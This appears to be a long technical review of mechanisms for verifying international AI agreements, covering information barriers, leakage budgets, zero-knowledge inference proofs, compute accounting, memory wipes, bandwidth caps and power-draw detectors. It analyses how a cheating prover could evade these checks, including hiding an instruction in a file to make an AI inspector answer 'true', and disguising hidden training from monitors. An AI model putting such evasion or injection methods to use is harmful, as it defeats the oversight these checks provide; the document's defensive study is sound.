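CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, was one of the first information barriers. It recorded a detailed gamma-ray spectrum but gave the inspector only a "go" or "no-go". *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) explains how CIVET's builders tried to make it easy to check. It had one custom digital board and no operating system, and four removable cards held all its software and data. The inspecting side supplied a card with check values for every word of the program, and the processor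 stopped if a word did not match. Engineers could look for hidden circuits by picking chips at random from a large batch and taking them apart. American agencies tried CIVET on warheads and components in exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*.

*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes TRIS, a system from Sandia National Laboratories that compared a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template. TRIS reduced each spectrum to 17 numbers, scored the difference between the two sets relative to the expected uncertainty, and confirmed the warhead if the score was below 4.

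A steel plate separated two processors inside TRIS. The "red" one handled the classified data, and the "black" one ran a keypad and a four-line display. During a measurement, only whole-number codes could pass between them, and each code stood for a fixed message that the inspector could read on the display.

Protecting the warhead's secrets took priority, so the host country had to supply the equipment, and the inspector had to check a machine built by the country under inspection. To test a TRIS device, the inspector typed in a number, and the device hashed it together with its own software. The result had to match that of an identical device with known software. This would expose altered software, but a processor with a hidden circuit could still return the right hash and then display a false result. Russian specialists who studied CIVET listed other possible tricks, including hidden memory,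 chips disguised as capacitors, and a radiation source behind the wall to imitate a warhead.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser concluded that almost thirty years of such work had produced no system that satisfied both sides. The host must be willing to let the device measure classified objects. The inspector must have high confidence in the result, which could mean examining the device afterwards, when it might still contain secrets. A Sandia project by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues likewise identified building a barrier that inspectors can authenticate as the central problem. Sandia has kept developing TRIS, and the third generation, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024), still has a red and a black side.

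Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid the distrust by using a 1980s Apple IIe. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors and was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined this kind of inspection, so its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for it. The prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) avoided electronics altogether in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

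A 4,200-transistor processor could make the final comparison in an AI audit, because an eight-bit processor can compare two 256-bit hashes one byte at a time in 32 steps. It cannot run a language model, however, and the complex part of the audit comes before the comparison. The nuclear work offers no ready solution for that part.

The separate clusters remove the need for one device that both sides trust, but examining the equipment afterwards is still a problem. Once the verifier's cluster has held the prover's weights, the prover is unlikely to let it leave for a laboratory, so the verifier would have to rely on guards and cameras to show that nobody had tampered with it. The prover can check equipment more easily, by asking for several identical clusters and taking apart one chosen at random before the others go into service.

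### A yearly leakage budget

The verdicts on an honest prover reveal almost nothing, but the verifier's cluster, like the hash processor in the tap, could leak information by failing on purpose. Suppose it gives a wrong result whenever a particular bit of the model weights is 1. The clusters then disagree and no result comes out, so the verifier learns that the bit is 1.

*A system overview* counts one bit for each such fault and wants the parties to agree on a maximum number. But if the verifier can tell which check failed, the choice of check also carries information. With $N$ separately reported checks and at most $k$ faults, the verifier's cluster can send up to

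$$\log_2\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose the parties open 3,000 records per day and tolerate 12 faults per year. If every record has its own result, $N$ is 1,095,000, and the 12 faults can leak 212 bits, almost 18 bits each. Combining each day's records into one result reduces $N$ to 365 and the leak to 73 bits.

Questions about content can reveal much more. Rowstron's design allows about 40 questions per session. Each question has four possible answers, so each answer reveals up to two bits and a session can reveal up to 80 bits. The table gives the yearly totals.

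| What leaves the environment | Most it could reveal in a year |
|---|---|
| One combined result per month | 12 bits |
| One combined result per day, with at most 12 faults | 73 bits |
| One result per record, with at most 12 faults | 212 bits |
| One 40-question session per week | 4,160 bits |
| One 40-question session for every opened record | 11 megabytes |

A budget that allowed one combined result per day and one session of questions per week would come to about 4,230 bits (530 bytes), roughly a paragraph of text. Nearly all of those bits would come from the questions.

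A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits, too many to leak through any of these channels. Smaller secrets, such as an encryption key or a paragraph describing a valuable training method, are more exposed. One session's 80 bits are too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key, as Rowstron argues, but four sessions allow 320 bits. The leakage budget therefore has to cover all sessions together, and the prover should keep long-lived keys out of the environment. *A system overview* leaves open how much leakage, if any, the parties should accept.

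These limits cover only the permitted messages. The time an answer takes can also carry information. Rowstron suggested returning every answer after the same fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this in. In the three-cluster design, the prover's equipment can control the timing. Radio signals and power lines would need separate protection.

### Judging whether the use was allowed

After a successful replay, the clusters must still check whether the agreement allows the computation. This is easy if the agreement uses a list of approved models, because the clusters can hash the weights and look for the hash on the list without any judgement. However, every updated version of a model would need its own entry.

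Deciding what an answer was for is harder. Suppose one record in a million serves a forbidden purpose, and a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, flags every such record but also one harmless record in 1,000. With 3,000 openings per day, it would flag about 1,100 harmless records per year and only one forbidden one. Counting only the records that a second classifier also flags would reduce the false alarms to about one per year, if the second had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's. In practice, both might well flag the same harmless record, such as an innocent question about toxic chemicals.

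A single record may also look harmless even when it is part of a harmful operation. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how customers use its models, has caught coordinated misuse while showing human readers only high-level summaries. According to *A system overview*, Anthropic deliberately does not let Clio's output trigger automatic enforcement. A flagged record in a treaty audit could lead to an accusation against a state, which seems to call for at least as much caution.

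Rowstron's tests give some idea of how reliable AI inspectors are, although they used computer code rather than customers' conversations. He gave the system 21 published computer science papers with their code and asked five questions about each, such as whether the code did what the paper described. Auditing each paper took 20 to 85 minutes. On the two most factual questions, the system gave the expected "yes" all but five times, and Rowstron considers those exceptions justified. When he paired the code with the wrong paper, the system answered "no" to both questions every time.

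The other three questions were about the code alone, such as whether it was complete or of production quality. Their answers should not have depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed when the paper did. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 per cent fits only if the answers to all five questions are counted. A question like "Is there a forbidden sequence in this dataset?" may therefore suit an AI inspector better than "Is this research dangerous?" Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand. The trusted execution environment was emulated, and the inspector sent what it read to a Gemini model outside that environment.

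A prover could also try to mislead the inspector by hiding an instruction in a file to ignore problems and answer "true". Rowstron's design cannot reliably prevent this, but it keeps a signed transcript that would prove the attempt later. However, the transcript belongs to the prover, and the verifier cannot read it unless the prover decrypts it. A court might order a company to decrypt it, but could hardly compel a rival state to do so.

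Using an AI inspector in all three clusters adds a complication, because the clusters' outputs must be identical and three different models could give different outputs on a borderline case even if no party had cheated. The parties could run one agreed model with bit-exact arithmetic in every cluster, but then a hidden instruction that fooled the model in one cluster would fool it in all three. Three different models would be harder to fool, but the parties would have to accept some honest disagreements, and the verifier's cluster could pass off a deliberate fault as one of them.

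## Replacing replay with zero-knowledge proofs

The isolated clusters are necessary because a computer has to read a record to replay it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover would check the record on its own machines and send the verifier a file showing that the check succeeded. None of the verifier's machines would hold the conversation or the weights.

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs took far too much computing to use on large models. For an audit that opens a few thousand records per day, the computing needed is now a smaller obstacle than two others. The leading systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one commercial services run, and they do not yet connect their proofs to recorded traffic.

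### What the prover would prove

The statement would be: "I know a set of weights that matches this commitment and a record that matches that hash, and the model turns the record's input into its output." In symbols, the prover shows that it knows weights $W$, an input $x$, an output $y$ and a salt $r$ such that

$$\mathrm{Com}(W)=c_W,\qquad H(r\,\|\,x\,\|\,y)=c,\qquad F(W,x,s)=y.$$

The verifier has only the weight commitment $c_W$, the traffic hash $c$ and the sampling seed $s$. $F$ is the agreed procedure for running the model.

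It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and there is a well-known shortcut for checking a product. Suppose the prover claims that $AB=C$ for matrices with 5,000 rows and columns. Working out the product in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers $v$ and test whether

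$$A(Bv)=Cv,$$

which takes 75 million. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ for almost every choice of $v$.

A proof system extends this idea to the whole model and keeps the matrices hidden. The prover records the intermediate numbers, commits to them with a Merkle tree, and answers random checks of the equations that connect them. It derives the random choices by hashing its earlier commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to take part. In a zero-knowledge system, the prover also mixes random numbers into whatever it reveals, to hide the original values.

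Committing to all those numbers takes a lot of work. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that commits to about 640 billion of them when a model with 32 billion weights processes one text of 16,384 tokens.

The verifier can check the finished proof at home. Checking involves no secrets, so the verifier can write its own software and needs no guards or one-way fibres. It also has no cluster inside the facility that could leak information through deliberate failures.

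The same commitment could show that the model in service is the one that passed its safety tests, if evaluators received a proof with each answer during testing. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought it was feasible to prove which version of a model is running with current methods. They also saw a commercial reason to develop such proofs, since AI companies want to detect tampering by their own staff.

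### The cost of a sampled audit

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still described the prover's extra work as prohibitive.

FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced on 2 November, is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Its developers tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8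 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving took 72 to 94 times as much accelerator time as vLLM needs to read the same text. Models write more slowly than they read, so the ratio should be lower for a service that does both.

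FlashProve handles 24 requests together in 223 seconds, so one H100 can produce

$$\frac{86{,}400}{223}\times 24\approx 9{,}300\ \text{proofs per day}.$$

If the prover supplies a valid proof for every record drawn that day, the detection formula gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.032 per cent of the facility's records are false. The table gives the same calculation for zkLLM and Sable, using the times in Solberg's paper and assuming that each proof checks the whole record.

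| System and model | Tokens per record | Proofs per accelerator per day | Accelerators for 3,000 proofs per day | Share ruled out by one accelerator's clean day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 107 | 28 | above 2.8% |
| FlashProve, 400 billion weights | 1,024 | 9,300 | 1 | above 0.032% |
| Sable, 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 1,365 | 3 | above 0.22% |
| Sable, 32 billion weights | 16,384 | 217 | 14 | above 1.4% |

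Even with zkLLM, a state could have afforded the 28 accelerators. At the rental price Solberg uses, $2.50 per accelerator-hour, 3,000 Sable proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost about $130. The verifier could also manage its share of the work. It would receive about 56 gigabytes of FlashProve proofs per day, which a 24-thread computer could check one after another in about 14 hours.

Zero-knowledge proofs would still be impractical without sampling, because proving all 17 billion of the reference facility's daily requests would take about 1.8 million H100s, nine times as many accelerators as the facility has.

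FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, while Cankaya's estimate for replay assumed 6,000 tokens per request. Longer conversations would need a different check, since an audit cannot safely exempt them. Sable handles longer texts, but it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. At 3,000 proofs per day, a provider would reach that number in about a week. FlashProve hides the weights for about 16 million requests, or about 15 years at the same rate, before the provider must prepare a new commitment.

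By default, each FlashProve proof also checks only one token, the one that follows the 1,024-token window. A small undeclared change to a model often leaves more than 95 per cent of tokens the same, so checking one token would expose such a false record less than one time in twenty. A day with no failed checks would then rule out only shares of false records above about 0.6 per cent. The developers also tested a setting that checks every token of an answer, which had no measurable effect on speed but applies a looser standard.

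### Whole numbers and floating point

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. If the prime were 7, $3\times5=15$ would come out as 1, and a prover could pass off 1 as the true answer. Designers therefore have to show that no sum in the model grows large enough to wrap. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 540 million, which is well below Solberg's prime of about 2.1 billion.

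Commercial models run in floating-point arithmetic, and proving every rounding step would take a lot of computation. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with one that uses only integers and looks up the values of functions such as exponentials in tables. Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, also uses integers for its matrix multiplications, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

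The most likely next token in FlashProve's integer version differed from that of the original 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of text and 9.4 per cent on another. If such differences were independent and occurred at the lower rate, a ten-token answer would have about an even chance of matching throughout, and a 600-token answer would have almost no chance.

Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the developers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An exact check would therefore have failed all 192, even though nobody had cheated.

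Solberg avoids the mismatch by serving the integer model to customers, which lowers quality somewhat. For Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by 8.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for a common 8-bit floating-point format. The effect on practical tasks seems smaller. Two newer models scored within 1.7 points of their original versions on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. With 32 customers at once, Solberg's software generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of the 8-bit format and took 2.7 times as long to process prompts.

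An agreement that required integer models would thus make the whole service somewhat worse so that auditors could check a few thousand records per day. It would also make replay easier, because the order of additions doesn't affect integer sums. But a hidden request in a batch would no longer leave the rounding differences that might expose it.

FlashProve's looser setting accepts tokens that were not the integer model's first choice. This allows for honest differences, but the proof no longer shows that the model would have written exactly that text. A server could hide messages in its choice of accepted tokens, as it could with tolerant replay.

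*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the commercial service as it is and proving small parts of the floating-point calculation. The provider saves intermediate numbers while the model runs and commits to them afterwards. The proof then covers a random selection of blocks, such as single matrix multiplications, and accepts small rounding errors in each. Because it checks each block from that block's own recorded inputs, the errors do not build up across the model.

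Spot checks inside a proof have a weakness that spot checks of records do not. A provider can generate the random selection again and again until it gets one that misses the false blocks. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. If half the computation is false, 105 random blocks miss all of it with probability $2^{-105}$, so even that many attempts succeed with a probability of only about

$$2^{64}\times2^{-105}=2^{-41}.$$

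By default, the system gives this guarantee only when at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is wrong. A provider could therefore replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth increases the number of samples in each of three categories from 105 to 691 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. In an audit, the two sides could jointly choose the random samples after the prover has committed, which would prevent the prover from making repeated attempts and reduce the number of samples needed.

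Song's design is at an earlier stage than FlashProve. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. Song reports no false alarms in nearly four million blocks and rows of numbers from honest runs of five models, so the tolerance seems workable, but it may still leave a determined state too much room to cheat.

### Connecting the proof to the record

FlashProve is designed for a customer who knows the question and the answer and wants to be sure that the advertised model produced that answer. Sable and FlashProve-Next also assume that whoever checks the proof can read the conversation. In an audit, the verifier must see neither the question nor the answer, so the prover would have to hide both and also prove that they match the hash from the tap.

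Proving the hashes should take little time. Solberg measured about 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte block of BLAKE3, in a component built to make Sable's proofs smaller. A group of 150 frames of 200 bytes each has about 470 such blocks, so proving its hash would add little more than a millisecond, provided the prover combined many groups to reach that speed.

The steps between the packets and the model would need more engineering. Inside the proof, the prover would have to remove the packet headers and wrappers, convert the text into tokens, and account for any encryption. If one hash covered frames from 150 customers, the prover could prove a single answer and treat the other frames as hidden bytes, but undeclared content in them would go unnoticed. To rule that out, the prover would have to prove all 150 answers.

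Even a proof tied to the traffic covers only the stated computation. Like a successful replay, it does not show which chip did the work. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts an answer that the provider cut short as a complete one. Sable covers both the sampling seed and the rule for when the model stops.

Some secrets may still get out. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture (the number and size of the model's layers and how they connect), which an AI company may consider valuable. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights. An audit can avoid this more easily than a live service, because nobody is waiting for the result and the prover can send all its proofs at a fixed hour. A missing proof is harder to disguise, so if rounding makes some honest records impossible to prove,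 the verifier learns something about the numbers inside the model from each failure.

The parties would also have to trust the mathematics and the software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the properties of their protocol. Help Net Security notes that the developers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. An error in the program that verifies the zero-knowledge proofs could let a prover forge any number of them. Using two independently written verifiers would reduce this risk, but would not help if the protocol itself were flawed.

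A valid proof doesn't show whether the agreement allowed the conversation either. The prover could, in principle, run an agreed classifier on the hidden text and prove that it returned "allowed", since a classifier is also a model. But any new question about an old record would need a new proof.

### Proofs of training

For training, the prover would show that it knows weights $W_t$ and $W_{t+1}$ and a batch of data that match three committed hashes, and that one declared training step on that batch turns $W_t$ into $W_{t+1}$. The proof for the next step would start from the commitment to $W_{t+1}$. If the last commitment in this chain were the $c_W$ used in the inference proofs, the training and inference proofs together would connect a customer's answer to the data that trained the model.

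Zero-knowledge proofs of training are much less advanced than proofs of inference. Published systems have mostly covered inference or fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. A design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which has not yet been built, aims to prove full training in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

The computing needed for proofs matters more here because each record is so large. FlashProve's proofs take 72 to 94 times as much computing as reading text. If the ratio were the same for training, proving 300 of 100,000 segments would take 22 to 28 per cent of the computing used in the original run. Proving 300 random steps instead would take 2 to 3 per cent if each segment contained ten steps. The ratio for training could well be higher, since a training step also calculates gradients, which vary enormously in size and are hard to represent with a few integer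 digits.

The mismatch between integers and floating point is also harder to avoid in training. A provider can convert a finished model to integers and serve the result, but repeating a finished training run in integer arithmetic would lead to different weights. The developer would have to train in integers from the beginning, which could produce a worse model, or wait for proofs that can handle floating-point training at full scale.

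## Accounting for activity that the records do not show

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs both need a record to check. If a cluster trains a model on data it already holds and sends nothing across a tapped link, the verifier has no hash of that training to sample, and sampling more records would not help. The declared records may not reveal the hidden work either, since a second job can run on the same chip without changing the declared answers.

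The usual way to rule out unrecorded activity is to show that verified work kept every accelerator busy, leaving no time for anything else to run. Petrie and colleagues, following Baker and colleagues, call this argument *compute accounting*. A developer could use it to prove that it had not trained a model above some size. It would submit every workload in its data centres for verification, then show that none belonged to such a run and that together they used all the capacity. The owner of a cluster for scientific simulations could use the same argument to show that its chips did no AI work in a given month.

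The sum does not have to come out exactly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show that too few unverified operations remain to carry out a violation:

$$C_{\text{capacity}}-C_{\text{verified}}<C_{\text{violation}}.$$

### How much a gap could hide

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 accelerators can produce 200 million tokens per second, and its records explain 150 million. A quarter of the capacity, or the work of 25,000 accelerators, is unaccounted for. At about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second each, over 30 days those accelerators could perform

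$$25{,}000\times4\times10^{14}\times2.6\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx2.6\times10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

That is more than twice the $10^{25}$-operation run that Shavit's chip inspections were meant to find. The records would have to account for about 90 per cent of the capacity to keep the gap below $10^{25}$ operations per month. Because a hidden run could last longer than a month, a stricter limit would be $10^{25}$ operations per year, which would require accounting for about 99.2 per cent.

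Sampling error is small by comparison. If an audit of 3,000 records, drawn in proportion to computing time, finds no false declarations, then at 95 per cent confidence such declarations could account for the work of at most 75 accelerators in this example. The records leave out the work of 25,000.

The figure of 200 million tokens per second is much harder to establish. Customers send fewer requests at night, so some accelerators will be idle. An idle accelerator and one training on local data both have empty traffic records. The prover will also report some servers as broken or under repair. Inspectors could require the prover to switch such servers off, but a commercial service needs spare capacity that can start within seconds.

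Tokens also differ in how much computing they take. A token at the end of a long conversation takes more than one at the beginning, and a service that reads long prompts has less time to write answers. The verifier can correct for this if the manifest lists the lengths. During training, accelerators often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job strictly requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator might exploit this difference to do forbidden work.

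The largest error may come from software improvements that the verifier doesn't know about. Suppose the verifier believes that each accelerator can generate 1,500 tokens per second, but the prover's engineers have raised the true figure to 2,000. The 150 million tokens per second in the records then seem to account for all 100,000 accelerators, when 75,000 could have produced them and 25,000 are spare. The prover would improve its software for ordinary commercial reasons, and its fastest code is probably a trade secret. A speed test in front of inspectors would give only a lower limit, since the prover could deliberately run slower code. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster, and the power it would draw.

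*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a finer version called *resource accounting*. An accelerator has memory, a connection to that memory, and arithmetic circuits, and a job can exhaust one while leaving room in another. Generating text mostly uses the memory connection, while reading a long prompt mostly uses the arithmetic circuits. The verifier would simulate how much of each resource the declared jobs should occupy and compare the result with the tokens or gradients the cluster produced. Bit-exact replay would help by confirming the batch sizes, the kernels and how the prover divided the model. The draft reports no test of the idea, only that other researchers have unpublished work under way.

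A gap of a few per cent therefore seems unavoidable even when the operator is honest, and in a large cluster that is a lot of computing. Auditors use the other checks to try to show that particular kinds of work did not happen in that gap.

### Challenging and wiping memory

A hidden training run has to keep its weights somewhere, so a verifier can check what a machine holds in memory. In a *memory challenge*, the verifier asks the machine to return the data at a random location before a deadline. This can show that a declared model is in the machine's memory. It can also show that nothing else is there, if the verifier first has the machine fill its entire memory with incompressible data.

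The deadline matters because a cheating server could fetch the answer from elsewhere. According to *A system overview*, a server's own memory responds in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds and reading from a very fast disk takes at least three. A probe right beside the server might detect the difference, since timing on a well-tuned connection varies by only tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. However, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell a server's own memory from another server's. Most of the related systems the draft cites put the probe inside the server or right next to it.

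Amodo Design has made a start on wiping, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a short random seed. From this the machine calculates a long series of labels, each of which is a hash of earlier labels, and writes one to every memory location. The verifier then requests labels from random locations. A machine that had kept something else in memory would have to recompute the missing labels before the deadline. If it can compute $q$ hashes in that time and needs at least $\gamma$ hashes to recover any label, the wipe is secure when

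$$q<\gamma.$$

The server processor in the tests could compute 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline. Amodo Design set $\gamma$ at 65,536, so a processor 1.6 times as fast could defeat that setting. A shorter deadline would widen the margin, and the company thinks modern data centre networks would allow one.

The calculation takes time because many labels are too easy to recompute and are used only to compute harder ones. Filling 130 gibibytes in one piece would take about nine trillion hashes, roughly 2,000 for every label kept, and more than 60 hours. Dividing the memory into small pieces greatly reduces the work. Scaling up measurements from an H200 server, Amodo Design estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, excluding its disks. This replaces an earlier estimate that wrongly counted some of the easy labels. The company has also run the basic procedure on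 a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached disk.

Disks are the bottleneck in wiping a system. The one-terabyte disk in the tests was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 mebibytes per second once its fast cache was full. At that speed, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks would take more than 24 hours. Amodo Design wants to find out whether several disks can be wiped in parallel, and whether data centres could keep storage apart from the computing trays.

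A weekly 43-minute wipe would use 0.4 per cent of the cluster's time. In the example above, the 25,000 unexplained accelerators could perform about $6\times10^{24}$ operations between wipes. To continue a training run after a wipe, the prover would have to save the weights beforehand, either on a disk or by sending them out past a tap. A weekly wipe that included the disks would take a seventh of the cluster's time, which few operators would accept. Separate storage behind a tap looks more practical, because anything the prover saved there would leave a record.

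The wipe also has to cover every connected machine at once, or the prover could move data between machines to avoid it. The wiping software needs some memory too, which Amodo Design hopes to keep below one gibibyte. If that limit applies to each tray of four accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have up to 25 tebibytes left unwiped. A trillion-weight model and its running averages would fit into that space more than four times over, although the prover would have to scatter them across 25,000 trays. Network switches also have memory, and nobody has worked out how to wipe it.

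### Limiting and sampling the traffic between servers

A cap on the bandwidth between groups of accelerators, meant to block large training runs but not inference, would work without anyone reading the traffic.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype with two servers, each holding two A100s. The servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second when training language models together, but only about 10 kilobytes per second when serving text. Image generation was the most demanding kind of inference, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. The researchers proposed a cap of one megabyte per second. At that rate, exchanging one full set of gradients for a trillion-weight model would take about 23 days.

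DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, has each server train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging its results. In another test, it reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm. Future methods might need less bandwidth.

The right cap is uncertain. For 72 accelerators serving the large model DeepSeek-R1, the researchers estimate 1.4 megabytes per second, which is above the cap they propose. Loading a model before the service starts also exceeds the cap, so the parties would need to make an exception, perhaps by sending approved models through a server that the verifier trusts.

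The prototype measured traffic with software on the prover's own machines, and the researchers call these measurements trivially easy to falsify. Amodo Design has built a version that uses programmable network cards, which is a step towards hardware that a verifier could check. Even a perfect cap on traffic between groups would leave some training unaffected. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, and some fine-tuning methods update only a small share of the weights, but the researchers tested neither. The cap would also not limit training inside a group.

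Sampling the backend traffic would show what the accelerators were calculating as well as how much they sent. If a few hundred random captures included a tensor from a hidden job, the prover would have to name a declared job whose replay produced the same numbers. But nobody has tried this in a working cluster, and the sampling would still miss a job that stays inside one copper-wired rack.

### Measuring power

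Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might reveal work that never touches the network. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation would still be possible if the meter were perfect. The total energy is

$$E=r_d C_d+r_h C_h+E_0,$$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy each one takes, and $E_0$ covers everything else, such as the power an idle chip draws. The verifier knows $E$ and $C_d$ but not the other quantities.

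However, the energy per operation varies. On an A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the data, while hidden 8-bit operations could take as little as 0.51. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could reach at 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the declared work took only 1.10, the unused 1.09 picojoules per declared operation would be enough to run about two hidden 8-bit operations.

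Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. With both limits in place, hidden work could equal at most 1.16 times everything the machine could do in 16-bit arithmetic. This upper bound assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, and it can exceed 1 because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule in which the hidden share was at least 0.41. An auditor can therefore learn little from a total energy reading alone.

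Energy measurements are more informative when combined with the audit. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, it learns roughly how much energy that work should have taken. In the most restricted case that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share falls to 0.059. If results from single A100s hold for a whole cluster, 100,000 accelerators could still hide the work of 5,900 running at full rated speed. The experiments relied on the chip's own energy counter, which a verifier could not trust. In theory, the hidden share reaches zero when declared work uses all of the arithmetic capacity, but generating text usually leaves some of it free.

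The pattern of the current over time is more informative than the total. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and other work, and two studies reported accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent. Some disguises that the detectors had not seen reduced detection to between 43 and 88 per cent. In one of the studies, adding a test for weight updates brought it back to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on declared work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar. A probe clamped around the supply cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, generating text or training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 scored episodes of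 training hidden in inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At the observed rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 11,000 false alarms per hour. The true rate could be quite different, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The parties would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when alarms occurred on many chips at once. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

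The method depends on a good reference recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A reference that contains training is worse, because the monitor then raises no alarm for training. With a reference from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

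All of these tests used one chip and a model with 168 million weights. An operator that serves many models would need a recording of every declared workload. The result is encouraging, but Kimpson did not test an opponent that adjusts its disguise to the detector, so we still know little about how well the detector would work against a determined state.

### Information that could leave unexplained

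Even if hidden work escapes all these checks, its results may have to leave the facility to be useful, and the Secure Gateway Device is meant to make that difficult. Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much information could still pass through the device from a facility with 200,000 accelerators.

| Kind of unexplained information | Estimated size | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in model outputs | Up to 40 megabits per second | Bit-exact replay |
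| Apparent hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Screening the records for unusual failure rates |
| Timing and order of messages | No estimate for what remains after the defence | A fixed schedule and a fixed order of connections |

The first row of the table assumes tolerant replay, which leaves about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. At 2,000 tokens per second, each running at full capacity, the accelerators produce 400 million tokens per second, so

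$$4\times10^{8}\times0.1=4\times10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

At that rate, the prover could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days, but for a facility that sends out about one terabyte of text per day. The facility here would send nearly 140 terabytes per day at four bytes per token. The three-day figure is a worst case because it assumes that the prover controls every answer.

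Bit-exact replay removes the tolerance behind the 40-megabit figure, so an answer that passes can carry almost no extra information, apart from the slight influence of batch sizes. The prover could still send altered answers and hope the verifier never samples them, but each one would be a false record. A modest sample would almost certainly expose an attempt to send a whole model this way, but it would probably miss a short message in a handful of answers.

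Cankaya and colleagues suggest another defence for services that cannot reproduce every bit. The active warden would add a little noise to the model's scores and choose each token itself, so that rounding differences would no longer matter. They estimate that this would add less than 0.02 per cent to the time per token, but nobody has built it.

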